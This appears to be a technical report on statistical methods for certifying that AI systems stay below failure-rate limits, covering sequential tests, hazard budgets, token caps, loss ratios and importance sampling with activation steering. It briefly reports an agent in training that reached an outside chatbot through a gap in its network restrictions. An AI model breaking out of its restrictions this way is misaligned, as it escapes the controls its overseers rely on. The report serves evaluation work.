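Safety requirements often cover several hazards, such as leaking private data, writing malware and giving dangerous medical advice. A single test on a mixture of hazards can miss a high failure rate on one of them. If a system fails 5% of the time on one hazard and never on nine others, its failure rate on an equal mixture of the ten is 0.5%, and it passes the 773-trial test 46% of the time.

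Suppose instead that the evaluator tests ten hazards separately, each with a 1% limit, and certifies the system only if it passes all ten tests. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests. A system that is unsafe on any hazard passes that hazard's test at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the other nine tests can only lower its chance of getting a certificate.

This protection makes it harder for good systems to pass. A system with a failure rate of 0.2% on every hazard passes each 773-trial test 92.9% of the time, but passes all ten only 48% of the time. Raising that to 90% with fixed-size tests takes 1,312 trials per hazard, or 13,120 in total, with up to seven failures allowed on each hazard. But a system that fails 0.05% of the time on each hazard passes all ten of the original tests 99% of the time.

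Issuing a separate certificate for each hazard requires a correction for multiple tests. Without one, a system at the limit on all ten hazards would have a 40% chance of getting at least one certificate by luck. Under the Bonferroni correction, each test may pass an unsafe system at most 0.5% of the time. Certifying a hazard with no failures then takes 528 trials instead of 299, and a good system gets through them without a failure only 35% of the time. Giving a good system at least a 90% chance of passing on each hazard takes about 1,410 trials per hazard, with up to five failures allowed.

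For e-processes, Lindon mentions a procedure called e-BH that gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the expected share of certificates that are wrong, however the tests are correlated. With ten hazards, it certifies all of them if every bettor's capital reaches 20, but if only one hazard is to be certified, its bettor's capital must reach 200. At a stake of 80%, capital reaches 200 at trial 659 if there are no failures. e-BH is suitable when a few wrong certificates are tolerable, but not when a single one could be disastrous.

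One run can count for several hazards. If an agent does ordinary office work and the grader checks each run for both data leaks and unauthorised purchases, the same 773 trials can test both. The rule that every test must pass and the Bonferroni correction both still limit false passes to 5%, because neither requires the tests to be independent. The tasks must give each kind of failure a realistic chance to occur.

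### Moving trials towards undecided hazards

Fixed-size tests waste trials on hazards that already have a clear result. An evaluator can instead keep a separate e-process for each hazard, stop testing a hazard when its capital reaches 20, and use the remaining trials on the others. The choice of which hazard to test next can depend on all earlier results, as the stake can, without weakening the guarantee.

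If ten hazards share a budget of 7,730 trials, the same total as ten 773-trial tests, a system at the target on every hazard passes all ten about 88% of the time instead of 48%. Reaching 90% takes about 7,750 trials with a shared budget and 13,120 with fixed-size tests. Some hazards pass at trial 373, and their unused trials let others pass despite two or three failures. On average, testing all ten hazards uses about 6,200 trials.

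This simple rule works well when all the hazards can pass, but if some can't, it may spend the rest of the budget on them. Choosing among such options is the subject of the *thresholding bandit* problem. A bandit is a set of options, called arms, that a learner tries one at a time, and in this problem the learner must decide which arms have averages above a threshold. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares the problem to an exam with a pass mark, as opposed to a contest for the top places.

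In a near-optimal plan, the number of trials for an arm is proportional to one over the square of its distance from the threshold. The learner doesn't know those distances, so Locatelli and colleagues' algorithm, APT, estimates them. It tries each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the smallest value of

√(trials so far) · (|observed rate − threshold| + ε).

Misclassifying an arm whose true rate is within ε of the threshold doesn't count as an error. Setting ε above zero also stops such arms from taking up the whole budget. With a 1% threshold and three hazards whose failure rates are 0.2%, 0.9% and 5%, the plan with ε at zero would give 98% of the trials to the second hazard. With ε at 0.4 percentage points, it would give 84% to the second, 15% to the first and 1% to the third.

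Locatelli and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic terms, no algorithm can have a lower error rate than APT. But the constants are large. For ten hazards at the 0.2% target and 10,000 trials, the theorem guarantees nothing, because its upper bound on the chance of an error is above 100%.

APT also works poorly when failures are rare. If a good hazard fails on its first trial, its observed rate is 100% and it looks far from the limit. With ε at zero, APT would not test it again until every clean hazard had about 9,800 trials. An evaluator could prevent this by giving every hazard a few hundred trials first. It also seems best to use the bandit only to choose the next hazard, and to use the e-processes to reach the verdicts.

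Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, minimise the expected number of misclassified arms instead of the chance of any error. That goal is better suited to certifying each hazard separately, since a hazard whose failure rate is very close to the threshold shouldn't use up trials that could settle nine others. If the system needs to pass every hazard, the evaluator should start with the one it is most likely to fail, because a definite fail on one hazard ends the test.

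*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to estimate how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above some threshold. It models each prompt's pass rate with a beta distribution and gives the next run to the prompt whose result should most reduce the uncertainty in that count. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs on average than spreading the runs evenly, and on a set of conversations it took less than half as many.

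On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the method gained little because the model responded to nearly all of them the same way. A good system in a certification test is likely to behave similarly, with almost no failures on any prompt, so an evaluator shouldn't count on savings of 40%. The method also estimates the failure rate only for the prompts in the benchmark. To estimate the rate on new prompts, the evaluator still has to sample them.

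### Choosing which items to grade

Another way to save effort is to choose the most informative items from a large fixed pool. An evaluator who simply tests the items that look riskiest will overestimate the average failure rate. *CELEUS* corrects for this and lets the evaluator check the interval after every item:

1. Before grading starts, a cheap method gives each item a surrogate score, which is a guess at the grade it would receive.
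2. At each round, the evaluator draws an ungraded item at random, with higher probabilities for items whose surrogate scores are more likely to be wrong. Every remaining item keeps some minimum chance of selection.
3. The evaluator grades the chosen item and compares the grade with the surrogate score.
4. The round produces an estimate of the pool's average. It adds up the grades known before the round and the surrogate scores of the other items, divides by the pool size N, and adds a correction of (grade − surrogate)/(N · q), where q was the chosen item's probability of selection.
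5. The estimates feed a confidence sequence built from bets, and grading stops when the interval is narrow enough.

Dividing by q keeps the estimate unbiased because an item that is half as likely to be drawn counts twice as much when it is drawn. Suppose that in a pool of 1,000 responses, the surrogate gives ten suspicious ones a score of 0.5 and the rest a score of 0, so its average is 0.5%. The evaluator gives each suspicious response a 5% chance of selection and divides the remaining 50% equally among the other 990. If the first draw is a suspicious response that proves to be a failure, the estimate is 1.5%, and if it proves harmless, the estimate is −0.5%. If the first draw is an unsuspicious response that proves to be a failure, the estimate is nearly 200%. A single estimate can fall below 0% or above 100%, but the estimates are correct on average, and a good surrogate makes extreme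 ones rare.

In its experiments, *CELEUS* reached the desired precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded items than the baselines. Part of this reduction came from surrogate scores from small models (7 to 8 billion parameters), which improved efficiency by 10% to 23% over the same method without surrogates.

These savings are in grading. The selection rule uses the system's outputs for the whole pool, so the evaluator still has to run the system on all of it. This helps when people grade the answers, but not when the runs are the main expense.

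The interval must also be wider if the claim covers future prompts as well as the pool. *CELEUS* widens it with Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose for rare failures. If half of the permitted 5% error probability goes to this step, the extra margin is 4.7 percentage points for a pool of 1,000 and 1.5 points for a pool of 10,000. Getting the margin below half a point takes a pool of about 88,000. In this form, the method is therefore better suited to estimating ordinary benchmark scores than to showing that a failure rate is below 1%.

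*CELEUS* responded to a weakness in an earlier method, *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Cer-Eval* divides the test items into groups with similar results and draws the next item from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. A group in which nearly every item has the same result needs few trials. In tests of GPT-4o on three benchmarks, this method used 20% to 40% fewer items.

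Wang and colleagues prove their guarantee for groups that are given in advance. In practice, their algorithm forms the groups from items it has already graded, then uses the same grades to calculate each group's interval. If 2 of the first 100 items fail, for example, the algorithm may put the two failures in one group and the 98 successes in another. Both groups then look perfectly uniform, partly because the algorithm used the results to separate them. The intervals can therefore be too narrow and miss the true average more often than stated. *CELEUS* includes a test designed to expose this problem, and its own intervals keep their coverage in that test.

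The proof also requires each group to be fairly large. With two groups and a permitted error of one percentage point, each must contain at least 5% of the items, so a group made up of the 1% of items that fail would be too small.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results on the same benchmark to predict how likely a new model is to answer each question correctly. They then ask the questions that should shrink the confidence interval fastest. The intervals remain valid whenever testing stops, even if the predictions are poor.

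Poor predictions and concentrating on a few questions both make the intervals shrink more slowly. A rarely chosen question has a large weight when it comes up, so the bettor must keep every bet small to avoid losing more than the available capital. If the least likely question has a tenth of the probability it would have under uniform sampling, the largest safe bet against a 1% average also falls to about a tenth. In some of Hsu and Shekhar's experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random beat the adaptive rules. For a new safety test with no records, uniform sampling seems the sensible default.

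### Fewer long runs or more short ones

How much of the budget an agent trial uses depends on how long the evaluator lets the agent run. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, which include the agent's reasoning and everything it reads. A lower cap allows more trials and a tighter bound on the failure rate, but it changes the system under test.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the cap matters. The team, mostly from AISI, gave six models far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit repeated answers:

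| Benchmark | Usual cap | Cap in the study | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
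| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little because their usual caps were already high. HealthBench gained little even though its cap was low, perhaps because the model can't check its answers by running code. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct. This feedback raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5, so an agent working alone may not get all of that gain.

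AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why the token cap matters most for dangerous abilities. The tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. At an 80% success rate, the best models tested could complete cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

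When the evaluator wants to certify that an agent lacks a dangerous ability, succeeding at the task counts as a failure of the system. A low token cap then makes a false pass more likely. Suppose an agent succeeds 0.1% of the time with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per run and 10% of the time with a cap of 50 million. A test of 1,000 short runs that allows four successes would pass this agent 99.6% of the time. The calculation is correct for short runs, but someone willing to pay for longer ones would still have an agent that succeeds one time in ten. The same token budget would cover only 50 long runs, but they would almost certainly include at least one success.

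If the requirement is that the agent finishes ordinary work, a low cap instead turns slow successes into failures and may cause the evaluator to reject a good system.

Several short runs can be a better use of tokens than one long run. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance of at least one correct answer rose from 42% with the single run to 61% with ten. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. Attackers can choose whichever division works best, so an evaluator who wants to rule out misuse needs to test more than one division.

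A reasonable plan starts with a pilot that raises the cap until the success rate levels off or the cost exceeds what a realistic user would spend. The evaluator then fixes the cap, excludes the pilot runs from the verdict, and uses the remaining tokens to run as many trials as possible. AISI is developing a similar idea, which it calls a "minimum informative budget". If too few tokens remain for enough trials, the evaluator has to accept a weaker bound or state on the certificate that it applies only to runs below the cap.

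It is hard to detect a levelling off in the success rate with few trials. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains require exponentially more tokens. AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show this trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times per condition, and five failures in a row rule out only success rates above 45% on that task.

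## How should the failure limit and the error rates be set?

So far the running example has assumed a 1% limit, a 0.2% target, and error rates of 5% and 10%. These numbers depend on how often people will use the system and how much harm a failure or a delay would do, so they can't be derived from statistical theory.

### Starting from the number of uses

A failure rate of 0.01% means about 100 failures in a million uses. If the failures are independent, the count will usually fall between 80 and 120. If they share a cause, such as a change to a website that confuses an agent, they may come in bursts.

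The same arithmetic run backwards gives a failure limit. If a developer expects M uses and can tolerate h failures on average, then

p0 = h / M.

| Expected uses | Failures tolerated | Failure limit | Clean trials for a 5% chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 299 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% | about 3 million |

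The last column is roughly 3M/h, so a developer who can tolerate only one failure has to run about three trials for each use after release. A developer who can't run that many can limit the release instead. For example, 1,000 trials without a failure support a failure limit of 0.3%, which allows about 3,300 uses before the expected number of failures exceeds ten.

Sometimes even one failure is too many. For a 90% chance of no failures in a million uses, the failure rate has to be below about one in 9.5 million.

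The limit can be higher if another safeguard catches failures before they do harm. A filter that stops nine in ten of them allows the model to fail ten times as often. But this assumes that the filter works equally well on the most serious failures, so testing the model and the filter together is safer.

The developer also has to count uses and failures in the same unit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each action has a 0.01% chance of being unwanted and a run contains 1,000 independent actions, 9.5% of runs will include at least one unwanted action.

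Testing can miss failures that are rare per message but still occur many times in a large deployment. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's answers with a new model's and checks the results for failures. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that rate would still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

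### When a task takes several steps

Exposure also matters within a single task. To test whether an agent could complete a dangerous project, such as setting up its own servers, evaluators may divide the project into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what evaluators can conclude if the agent never passes a milestone. The conclusion depends on how many attempts the agent will get once deployed and how much progress it loses when an attempt fails.

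Their example uses published results for two early Gemini models on a task with four milestones. Each model failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone. The aim is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that an agent with this record has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within a given number of attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. The record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

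If the chance of passing is the same at all four milestones, the zero-failure formula puts an upper bound of 8.8% on that chance after forty failed attempts.

If failures erase all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. At 8.8% per success, the probability of this is about 0.006%. A run of four could start at 166 points in 169 attempts, and multiplying the two numbers gives a risk of just under 1%. This is a slight overestimate because it counts overlapping runs separately. A computer-assisted proof raises the maximum from 169 to 185 attempts.

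If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes don't have to be consecutive. Ten attempts have only 7 places for an unbroken run of four, but there are 210 ways to choose which four attempts succeed. The chance of completing the task is 0.8% after ten attempts, 1.2% after eleven and over 99.9% after 169. The same record can therefore support a 1% limit when the agent needs an unbroken run, yet be compatible with near-certain completion when it keeps its progress.

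The number of test attempts needed differs just as much. Suppose the evaluator wants to show, with the same confidence, that the agent has at most a 0.01% chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, this takes about 1,200 failed test attempts if the agent always starts again and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

Many real tasks fall in between, with checkpoints that save some of the progress. When completion is rare and the agent has many attempts, the best plan divides the tests equally among the milestones in the stretches that remain hard to finish. A stretch the agent will almost certainly finish needs very few tests, because repeated failures there only delay the agent.

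These results depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*. Under this assumption, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the deployment. The test doesn't check this, and an agent that learns from its failures would violate it.

A cause shared by all the attempts would violate it too. Suppose a stolen password works in 8.8% of deployments, and an agent whose password works passes every milestone. Tests in fresh environments would measure an 8.8% success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying those rates gives a 0.8% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 8.8%.

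The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which milestone-based estimates could understate how often agents completed whole tasks. In a related case, OpenAI found that a long-running model failed during internal use in ways that its existing tests had missed. It concluded that evaluations are most useful when they match real deployments in the mix of tasks and the length of the runs.

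### From losses to a standard of evidence

The failure limit defines an unsafe system, but the evaluator still has to decide how much evidence to require before deploying one that seems safe. Kaur derives this from the *loss ratio*, L, which is the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Deployment has the lower expected cost when

P(unsafe) · L ≤ P(safe),

or in other words when the odds that the system is unsafe are no higher than 1/L.

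To get these odds, the evaluator multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, here unsafe over safe. In Kaur's example, an unsafe system fails 1% of the time and a safe one fails half as often. After n clean trials, the ratio is (0.99/0.995)^n. If the prior odds are even and an unsafe deployment costs 100 times as much as a delay, the ratio has to fall to 0.01, which takes 915 clean trials:

| Unsafe rate | Safe rate | Clean trials for a loss ratio of 100 | Clean trials for a 5% chance of a false pass |
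|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 | 29,956 |

The two standards differ partly because the 5% rule limits only how often unsafe systems pass. A system that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, compared with 5% for a system at the limit, so a clean record isn't strong evidence that the system is the safer kind. Starting from even odds, a clean record leaves an 18% chance that the system is unsafe. If delaying a safe system is a loss of 1 unit and deploying an unsafe one is a loss of 100, the expected loss is 18 units from deploying and 0.8 from waiting. At even prior odds, 299 clean trials would justify deployment only if the loss from an unsafe deployment were no more than about 4.5 times the loss from a delay.

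Very few safe systems would meet the standard in the minimum of 915 trials. A system that fails 0.5% of the time has a 1% chance of completing that many without a failure. Each failure doubles the odds that the system is unsafe and takes about 138 more clean trials to offset. On average, a system with a 0.5% failure rate would need about 3,000 trials to meet the standard.

A lower target rate makes the standard easier to meet. With the running example's target of 0.2% and the same loss ratio and prior odds, a system with no failures passes at trial 573, one with a single failure at trial 774, and one with two failures at trial 975. About 72% of good systems would pass within the budget of 1,000 trials, compared with 90% under the threshold of 20 in the section on e-processes, but the chance of a false pass falls from 4.5% to 0.7%.

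The number of trials rises slowly with the loss ratio. In Kaur's comparison of 1% with 0.5%, raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the requirement from 915 clean trials to 1,372. Lowering both failure rates tenfold multiplies the requirement by ten. The requirement also depends on the prior odds. An evaluator who is 90% sure that the system is safe needs 478 clean trials, while one who is 90% sure that it is unsafe needs 1,351.

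Kaur's method treats every system as having one of two failure rates, although the real rate could lie between or outside them. Showing that a new model fails half as often as an old one is a different task. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,679 prompts per model.

The loss ratio can also set alpha for an ordinary pass-or-fail test. A pass multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by at most alpha/(1 − beta), so the evaluator needs

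alpha ≤ (1 − beta) / (L · prior odds).

With the running example's error rates, a pass divides the odds by at least 18, so at even prior odds the test is suitable for loss ratios up to 18. A ratio of 100 requires an alpha of 0.9%. A fixed-size test would then need about 1,170 trials, more than the budget allows, with four failures allowed.

Someone who sees the full record can judge a system more accurately than this average allows. If the prior odds are even, a pass with three failures in the 773-trial test leaves odds of about 1 to 4 that the system is at the limit rather than the target. A pass with no failures leaves odds of about 1 to 500. Both systems get the same certificate, but at a loss ratio of 100, the evaluator should deploy only the one with no failures.

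### What a false fail costs

Withholding a pass from a good system can cause harm by delaying its use, so beta should be set with that harm in mind rather than left at whatever the budget allows. Suppose a new system fails 0.2% of the time and would replace one that fails 2% of the time. If people use the old system 100,000 times during the delay, a false fail causes about 1,800 extra failures.

Delays also hurt developers. The 日本時事新聞 report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. The agent had really broken out of its restrictions, so this was not a false fail, but a false fail could cause a similar delay without good reason. *OpenAI proposes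 shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards such a pause as a competitive disadvantage.

An evaluator can compare the cost of a false fail with the cost of preventing it. Moving from the 773-trial test to the 913-trial test adds 140 trials and raises a good system's chance of passing from 92.9% to 96.2%. If the system is good, the longer test is worth running when a false fail would cost more than running about 4,200 trials. A false fail would probably cost more than that for most commercial products, unless an expert has to grade each trial.

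Some developers deliberately accept more false fails. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Like certification, this approach puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. It produces false fails when the tests are too weak to clear a harmless model, so better tests can reduce false fails without relaxing the standard.

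### What published frameworks require

A numerical standard needs a failure rate, a confidence level and a defined set of cases. The requirement for the reactor software described in the section on Bayesian testing had all three. It was 99% confidence that the software failed on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The AI companies' standards described below are mostly qualitative.

OpenAI defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which specifies the size of the harm but not its acceptable probability. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company compares the model with descriptions of dangerous abilities, adds "appropriate safety margins" and makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The section on accepting risk gives no maximum failure rate or confidence level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise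 requires that risks be "sufficiently minimized" before the company deploys a highly capable model.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers training, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The document sets some precise limits, such as 35 seconds to stop a research model's output after an order to do so. But the newspaper's account of the three stages includes no requirement stated as a failure rate with a confidence level.

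OpenAI also uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and names NIST's risk management framework as an influence. OpenAI evidently thinks it can meet the Code without publishing a numerical failure limit, though the full framework could contain one.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine policies, including Anthropic's, that have capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds concern what a model can do, not how often it may fail. The paper also finds that xAI and Magic, unlike most other companies, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A benchmark score becomes a standard of the kind discussed here only if the policy also states how much uncertainty it allows.

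There are reasons not to set a numerical failure limit for the worst harms. If a company would accept a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic incident over a billion uses, the limit is one in a trillion per use. A zero-failure test of that limit would take about three trillion trials, which is not feasible. The next section discusses this problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

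This argument doesn't apply to common failures. Seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed have enough prompts for a zero-failure test at a 1% limit, if the prompts count as independent trials. Companies could therefore publish a limit and a confidence level for common, measurable failures and rely on other evidence for catastrophic ones.

### Who should choose the numbers

The developer bears the losses from a delay, but much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore choose too low a loss ratio. If the developer would lose ten times as much from an unsafe deployment as from a delay, Kaur's comparison of 1% with 0.5% requires 458 clean trials. If the total loss to everyone would be 100 times the loss from a delay, it requires 915.

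At OpenAI, the people who decide are inside the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Kaur argues that better statistical methods cannot remove this conflict of interest, and recommends independent evaluators who would also judge whether the test is adequate.

Independent evaluators can check a claim only if it is precise enough to be shown false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the discussion of outside audits is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or falsify. Cotra is mainly concerned with the loss of human control over AI, for which there are no settled methods of measurement. Companies have less excuse for vague claims about ordinary failure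 rates, because methods for measuring those already exist.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to set safety and security requirements and for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. But OpenAI's later proposal for shared safety checks does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*.

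A public body or another representative of the people at risk could reasonably set the failure limit and alpha, since those numbers determine how much danger those people face. The developer could choose the target rate, beta and the budget. An ambitious target or a small budget mostly increases the developer's own chance of a false fail, although users also lose if a better system arrives late.

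Both sides should fix the failure limit and error rates before the first trial. Kaur recommends publishing the harm categories, the rates the test should detect and the decision criteria in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose system fails six times in 1,000 trials could argue that 2% had always been an acceptable limit. The exact upper bound on that system's failure rate is about 1.2%, so it would pass under the new limit but not the original one.

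## What can be done when failures are too rare or too concentrated for plain sampling?

Plain sampling becomes impractical when the failure limit is very low, because a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. It can also miss failures that are common within a small group of cases and rare everywhere else. For rare failures, evaluators can use the model's internals, proofs about the software around it, or a statistical model of the failure rates, but each adds an assumption. For concentrated failures, they can search for the group where failures are common instead of drawing cases at random.

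### The rarity barrier

With a 5% chance of a false pass, the zero-failure test needs these numbers of trials:

| Failure limit | Clean trials needed | Chance that a system at the limit gets through 1,000 trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99% |

Stopping early cannot reduce these numbers. Suppose a sequential test with a 1% limit passed any system that had no failures in its first 200 trials. A system exactly at the limit would pass this way 13% of the time, so the test would break its 5% guarantee whatever its rule for the other runs.

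Of the eight public test suites that Kaur audited, seven are large enough to certify a failure rate below 1%, but none is large enough to certify one below 0.1%. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time, all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time, and all 2,100 questions in the largest suite 12% of the time. Kaur checked only the number of prompts and assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them. Some of the suites also don't measure harmful answers (XSTest counts refusals of harmless requests).

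When failures are rare, a single failure is also stronger evidence than a clean record. Kaur compares an unsafe system with a safe one that fails half as often. After 520 prompts, the odds that the system is the unsafe one change as follows:

| Failure rate of the unsafe system | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | divided by 14 | divided by 6.8 |
| 0.1% | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
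| 0.01% | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.9 |

If the unsafe system's failure rate is 1%, a record with one failure still favours the safe system, because the unsafe one would be expected to fail about five times. A clean record is almost no evidence of safety if that rate is 0.01%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean record can't halve the odds that the system is unsafe once the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%. If a type of harm might be that rare, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for larger test suites and state what other evidence they rely on.

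Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for passenger aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They consider it reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

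Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the barrier either, because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. Each fault that remains is harder to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In test data from a command and control system, it took 6,380 units of running time to reach an estimated average of 289 units between failures. Raising that average to 1,054 took 74,364 units, so nearly twelve times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

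Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing with evidence from good design and engineering practice lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to validate such extreme requirements for complex software. Similarly, in the self-driving-car example from the section on Bayesian testing, even 90% prior confidence only cut the required mileage to a quarter.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

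One way to study rare failures is *importance sampling*, which makes them common and then corrects the estimate for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model answers a given prompt harmfully, which is q(c) in the formula for the failure rate.

They first showed that such failures exist. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled randomly, it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

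The method has four steps:

1. The evaluator builds a less safe version of the model by *activation steering*. This means adding a fixed vector to the numbers that pass between the model's layers. The vector is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless examples.
2. The steered model answers the prompt k times, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or not.
3. For each harmful answer x, the evaluator calculates P(x), the probability that the original model would have written exactly that text, and Q(x), the same probability for the steered model.
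4. The estimate is the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the harmful answers, divided by k.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully 0.01% of the time and the steered model does so 50% of the time. In the ideal case, every harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the steered model, so each one counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If the steered model gives 500 answers, about 250 are harmful. Together they count as 0.05 failures, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 0.05/500, or 0.01%. The original model would usually give no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

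In practice the weights vary, and a few large ones can make the estimate unstable. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also moves the steered model further from the original. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models' token probabilities, or have the steered model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. They choose the steering strength, mixture and switching point using a tenth of the prompts, then apply those settings to all the prompts.

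With 1,000 answers per prompt, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 samples. The method also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, and saved the most samples when the fault was rarest.

That comparison covers only moderately rare failures. It left out prompts that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it can't confirm the method's smallest estimates, one of which is about five in a trillion.

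The estimated chance of failure also depends heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore little evidence that the model will be safe when the next user words the same request differently.

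They used the estimates from 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst case among new prompts, then checked the predictions on the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the split was random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were paraphrases of requests already in the 30%. This is an easier test than predicting the worst case for new kinds of request.

### Why an estimate is not yet a certificate

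Importance sampling gives the right failure rate on average, but a certificate needs an upper bound that is rarely too low. Suppose a model gives one kind of harmful answer 0.01% of the time and a second kind 0.1% of the time. Steering makes the first kind common but reduces the second to one in a million answers. In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about 0.01%, which is about a tenth of the true rate and so wrong in the unsafe direction. In the other 0.1%, it appears once with a weight of 1,000, and the estimate jumps to about 100%, which brings the average over many tests up to the true rate.

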